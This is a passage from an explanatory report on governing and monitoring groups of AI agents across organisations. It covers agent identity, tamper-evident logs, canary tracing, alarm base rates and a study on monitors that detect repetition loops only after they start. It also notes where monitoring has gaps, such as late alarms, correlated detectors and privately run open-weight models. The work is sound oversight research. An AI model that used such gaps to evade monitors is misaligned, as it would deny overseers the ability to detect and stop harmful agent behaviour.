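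Even a test that includes the right models may not reveal the hazard. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that agents adapt to each other as they interact. A pair of agents may cause trouble only after a particular sequence of messages, which a handful of runs could easily miss.

Evaluators also can't safely shorten the list by keeping only the models that seem dangerous when tested alone. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four single-agent safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them similarly. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that looks safe enough to leave out based on one benchmark may be among the worst on another.

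### Why groups have no clear red line

None of the company frameworks and international statements discussed so far sets a numerical red line for a group of agents, although a more specialised standard may. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, advises organisations to test for behaviour that emerges between agents, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. The paper calls multi-agent governance "a pressing challenge", but its guidance on multi-agent stability doesn't specify how much emergent behaviour is too much.

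The measurement problems are probably one reason. A threshold for a model can apply wherever people use that model, while a threshold for a group would need to state which agents, permissions and channels it covers. If it covered only one configuration, it would no longer apply once a customer added an agent. If it covered every configuration, nobody could show that all the groups a model might join stayed below it. Responsibility is also unclear when the agents belong to different companies, because there may be no company that can test the whole group.

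Developers can set useful limits before solving all of this. They could agree on a line for a specified range, such as "no group of up to 100 agents with these tools may complete the simulated attack in more than 1% of runs", and require new tests for anything outside it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic's Managed Agents service already limits how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate work. A cap like this could provide a safety margin if the developer measured the critical group size and set the cap well below it.

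## Monitoring agents across many organisations

A developer can cap the number of agents in a session only for agents it runs itself. Once customers deploy those agents, the agents interact with other developers' agents in combinations that nobody has tested. If 1,000 companies each run one agent, there are 499,500 possible pairs. If every company then changes its agent's model, instructions or tools once a month, each change creates 999 new pairs, or about a million a month in total.

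*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason why testing before release is not enough. Customers can fine-tune a model, connect it to new tools or organise its work so that it pursues goals more effectively. The paper argues that governing agents requires visibility, meaning information about who uses them, where, why and how.

What a company can do about other agents depends on who governs them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings:

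- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and follow agreed rules.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority.

In a federated marketplace, no member acting alone can stop another member's agents. On the open internet, a company depends even more on public infrastructure and collective action. Reid and colleagues find that some risks there are not the responsibility of any existing organisation.

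### What each organisation can see

Suppose an agent at a credit-rating firm misreads a figure in a healthy manufacturer's accounts and rates the company as close to insolvency. An insurer's agent reads the rating and withdraws its cover. A supplier's agent also reads it and demands payment in advance. The agent at the manufacturer's bank sees three warnings, all caused by the same error, and cancels the manufacturer's loan, which may cause the company to fail.

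Suppose that 2% of such companies are close to insolvency, and that each independent warning multiplies the odds by 10. One warning raises the probability to 17%, and three independent warnings raise it to 95%. But these three warnings all come from the same misreading, so together they should count for no more than one.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it would notice here |
|---|---|---|
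| Developer of the bank's model | What the model reads and writes, if the developer runs it | A sensible response to three warnings |
| Bank | Everything its own agent reads and does | Three warnings that look independent |
| Cloud provider | Which customers use its computers, and how heavily | Ordinary use |
| Rating firm | Requests to its own service | Several companies looking up one manufacturer |

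The insurer and the supplier each know that they relied on the rating, but they have no reason to tell the bank. Even the second column may overstate the available information. Chan and colleagues point out that the company running an agent could store everything the agent receives but may choose not to, out of respect for users' privacy.

Agents could also react to each other's reactions. The rating firm's agent could take the cancelled loan as confirmation of its mistaken rating and lower the rating again. Chan and colleagues give the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs destabilised the market, as a real case of this kind of feedback loop.

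### The parts of a monitoring system

Someone would have to connect records from at least four companies to catch the mistake in time. Many of the tools for this already exist within individual companies, but few work across companies.

| Part | Already in use | Proposed or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable identity | Signed web requests, cloud identity services | Registers that cover all developers |
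| Logs | Logging within companies | A common format and shared access |
| Records of messages | Records within one group of agents | Records that follow a message between companies |
| Aggregate measures | Developers' reports on their own users | Figures that combine several developers |
| Alarms | Monitors within one company's systems | Alarms for hazards that span companies |
| A body that can act | Companies that stop their own agents | A body with authority over several companies |

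A log is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent took the action. The companion report on managing agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends giving agents unique, verifiable identifiers. Their credentials should be limited in scope and time, and agents should not be able to pass them on. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe how a service could check the identity of a person or company and link it to an agent, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. An agent ID would then carry further information about one running copy of the agent, such as certificates for the tools it may use.

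Some methods of identifying agents already work. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can check that a request came from it. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, which makes stolen credentials useless elsewhere. The more ambitious schemes are still plans. In 2026, for example, China's internet regulator called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certificates.

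An ID helps only if other organisations recognise it. If 30% of agents carry a recognised ID and agents meet at random, both sides can identify each other in only 9% of encounters. With 80% adoption, the figure is 64%. Permanent credentials may also be impractical for single-task agents, because another agent may create and discard them too quickly.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all. An investigating authority places a distinctive marker, called a canary, in material the agent reads. The company that supplies the agent's model then searches its records for the marker to find the account responsible. The paper reports near-perfect detection when the agent's owner isn't trying to hide. The method needs a supplier that keeps searchable records, so it would not identify someone who runs a downloaded model privately.

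Logs should be easier to obtain from agents than from people, because developers can design agents to record their own work, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes. The Singapore companion report recommends that these logs include what an agent read, which tools it used, what happened and which plans it rejected. It also recommends making them tamper-evident. One way to do this is to store in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, the code calculated from it will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

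OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, is developing common terms for agents' actions, so that tools from different companies can read the same log. But a common format doesn't give one organisation the right to read another's logs. The EU AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems once its rules for them apply, but many agents will fall outside that category.

TrinityGuard, which Wang and colleagues also use for testing, already records the messages within a group of agents while the group is running. Each type of risk has its own monitor that checks these records, and all the monitors share one store of alerts. This works because one operator controls the whole group. Under the Singapore companion report, whoever coordinates a group of agents is responsible for keeping its records coherent across organisations. In the credit example nobody coordinates the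 agents, since they only read each other's decisions.

A simpler record might still be enough there. If each decision came with a list of its sources, the insurer's and the supplier's decisions would both list the same rating. The bank's agent could then count one source instead of three, without seeing anything else in the other companies' logs.

Aggregate measures can reveal harms that are too small to notice in any one company. Chan and colleagues use hiring as an example. Suppose 1,000 companies use similar agents to make 20 hires each, choosing between equally qualified applicants from two equally large groups. If the agents favour one group by 55% to 45%, a typical company will hire 11 people from that group and nine from the other, which could easily be chance. Across all 20,000 hires, the split would be about 11,000 to 9,000. An unbiased process would almost never produce a gap that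 large, because the favoured group's total is 14 standard deviations above the expected 10,000.

Developers publish some figures, such as Anthropic's Economic Index, on how people use their own models. These figures cannot show a pattern that appears only in combined data from several developers. The Singapore Consensus lists privacy and the lack of infrastructure for sharing findings among the obstacles.

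Alarms need to work while agents are running, because an agent that stores new information may stop behaving as it did when its owner approved it. The Singapore companion report calls the principle of checking for such changes "runtime assurance", and says the monitor must not rely on the agent's own account of its behaviour. Developers can already catch some misuse of their own models. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to use Claude for automated cyberattacks. But most tools for catching misuse work inside individual systems, and the Singapore Consensus considers detection and remedy less mature than identity.

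Finally, an alarm has to reach somebody who can act. A marketplace could give its operator the power to suspend any member's agent. In the credit example, a financial regulator might be able to order the bank and the insurer to pause, but it may have no power over the supplier. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support identifiers that show which developer is accountable, and work with developers to understand how agents behave. Both would help a regulator find the right company, but the regulator would still need legal power to demand records and stop an agent.

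### Ten hazards in a million sessions

Even a good detector can overwhelm the people who have to respond to its alarms. Suppose agents complete 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are hazardous. A detector that catches 90% of hazardous sessions and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless ones will produce 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

To calculate the share of alarms that are real, let *π* be the share of sessions that are hazardous, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate. Then

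P(hazard | alarm) = *sπ* ÷ (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

In the example, the share of alarms that are real is 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%. If a person needs half an hour to check each alarm, finding the nine hazards takes about 500 hours. Reducing false alarms would raise the share of real alarms much more than catching every hazard, which would raise it only to 1%.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
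|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

One way to reduce false alarms is to pass each alarm to a second detector. If the second detector confirms 90% of the real hazards and 1% of the false alarms, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. But if both detectors tend to make the same mistakes and the second confirms half of the false alarms, 500 false alarms remain.

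Linking sessions can help even more when the harm is spread across a group of them. Suppose the million sessions belong to 10,000 groups of 100, and the sessions in one group are doing something harmful together. Each looks almost harmless on its own, so a detector flags only 5% of them, compared with 0.1% of harmless sessions. A reviewer who checked the flagged sessions one by one would find about five correct flags among 1,000 false ones.

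If an alarm goes off only when a group has at least three flags, the harmful group has an 88% chance of setting it off, while a harmless group has a chance of about 0.015%. Nearly 10,000 harmless groups would then produce one or two false alarms. Shared identifiers and message records could therefore make a weak detector useful, because they show which sessions belong together. The calculation assumes that false flags are independent. If an unusual but harmless tool triggered the detector in every session of a group, there would be many more false alarms.

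### An alarm can be accurate and late

These figures measure how many hazards a detector catches, but not when it catches them. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured both for a simple failure, in which a language model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. They took three small open models, sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, and located the point where each loop began. People checked every possible loop in the test data.

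They compared several monitors, including a rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the length limit. Another was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. They set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate dataset would raise an alarm.

The usual measure of such monitors is the AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failing response higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

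| Model | Monitor | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after the loop began |
| Apertus | Probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | Length rule | 0.9988 | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama | Probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | Length rule | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |
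| Mistral | Probe | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

By AUROC, the length rule is as good as the probe or slightly better on two of the three models. But it can never warn of a loop in advance, because the loop has already filled the rest of the response by the time the rule triggers. On Mistral, the probe detects loops well but usually late. De Negri and colleagues suspect that the signs of a coming loop may be weak or absent in that model until the loop begins.

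Early warning was also less reliable on prompts from sources that the researchers had kept out of training. The Llama and Mistral probes still raised an alarm for almost every loop, so checking only whether an alarm went off would not have revealed the problem. The share of first alarms that came before the loop fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

Repetition loops are mostly a nuisance, and the study did not test groups of agents. Its distinction may matter even more for groups, though, because several organisations need time to respond together. If one agent is affected when a hazard begins, and the number then doubles every *D* hours, the number affected when the response takes effect is

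*N* = 2^((*a* + *r*) ÷ *D*)

where *a* is the time of the alarm in hours after the hazard begins (negative if the alarm comes before) and *r* is the time the response takes. Suppose the number doubles every hour and the alarm comes two hours after the start. A company that can stop all the agents within an hour limits the damage to 8 agents. If five companies need six hours to agree on a pause, the number reaches 256. They could keep it to 8 only if the alarm came three hours before the hazard began.

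The start of a group hazard is harder to define than the start of a loop. In the Hugging Face incident, the starting point could be the agents' first message board or the attack more than two days later. An alarm between the two would be late if the hazard began with the message board, but early if it began with the attack. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge that their lead times for loops also depend on where they place the start. Anyone testing a monitor for groups should therefore fix the starting point and the false-alarm rate in advance, then report the lead time along with the detection rate.

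The false-alarm rate also has to suit the number of sessions monitored. The 5% rate in the study would mean about 50,000 false alarms in a million sessions. A monitor that gives useful warning at that rate may give none at 0.1%, because a stricter threshold usually delays the alarm until the signs are clearer.

### Objections to monitoring

Privacy is probably the most obvious concern, because agents' logs may contain medical questions, private messages and business plans. Chan and colleagues reply that an agent can be linked to a person without publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. A website might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

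This works well for identity but less well for the content of logs, which investigators sometimes need to read. Companies could keep the content themselves and share only limited facts, such as the list of sources in the credit example. Investigators would ask for the full record only after an alarm. Some hazards would not show up in the limited facts, but finding them doesn't seem to justify routinely collecting everyone's conversations.

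Companies also worry about trade secrets. The Singapore companion report cites the Cooperative AI Foundation's finding that commercial sensitivity can complicate joint tests of rival companies' agents. The usual reply is that competitors can cooperate on safety, and the Singapore Consensus compares shared incident reports to the accident data that aircraft manufacturers pool. The comparison is helpful, but harm caused by an agent can be easier to hide than a plane crash, because the company may be the only one that knows its agent was responsible. Companies would probably leave some of the most embarrassing incidents out of voluntary reports, so they should be required to report at least the serious ones.

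The cost of monitoring is largely the cost of people's time. If the million sessions in the earlier example took place in one day, checking every alarm would take about 63 full-time reviewers. Companies can reduce this by giving the closest monitoring to agents that can spend money, change important records or run code. They can also start with tools that work without wide adoption. Chan and colleagues note that a way to intervene in an agent's actions, or to undo them, is useful even if no other company has one.

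Open-weight models are a more serious gap, since people can run them on their own computers without joining any scheme. The Singapore Consensus estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. One option is to monitor agents at other points. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could help oversee large groups of agents that people run for themselves. Websites and other agents could also refuse to interact with agents that lack a certificate, much as browsers warn people about insecure sites.

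Requiring agents to carry certificates works better against hazards between agents than against misuse by one person. An agent has to contact other agents or services to take part in a joint hazard, and they can check its certificate when it does. A model that answers its owner's questions on a private computer may never contact anyone. Strict requirements would also shut out hobbyists and small companies if certificates were expensive, so a service might require them only for consequential actions such as moving money.

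The last objection is that monitoring could itself create a dangerous concentration of power. Anyone who held the combined records of many companies' agents would know a great deal about what people buy, write and plan, and a government or company could abuse that knowledge. Because of this risk, Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption of their measures. They first want more research on how the measures work and how to limit the harm.

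A partial solution is to leave the records with the companies that made them and let an authorised body send specific questions. No single database would then hold everything, and each company could log the questions so that a court or auditor could check them later. But if an investigator had to ask five companies in turn and each took an hour to reply, a hazard that affected twice as many agents every hour would affect 32 times as many by the last reply. To save time, companies could agree in advance to answer a few narrow questions automatically, such as whether any of their agents had relied on a particular faulty rating that day. A person could still review requests for anything more revealing.
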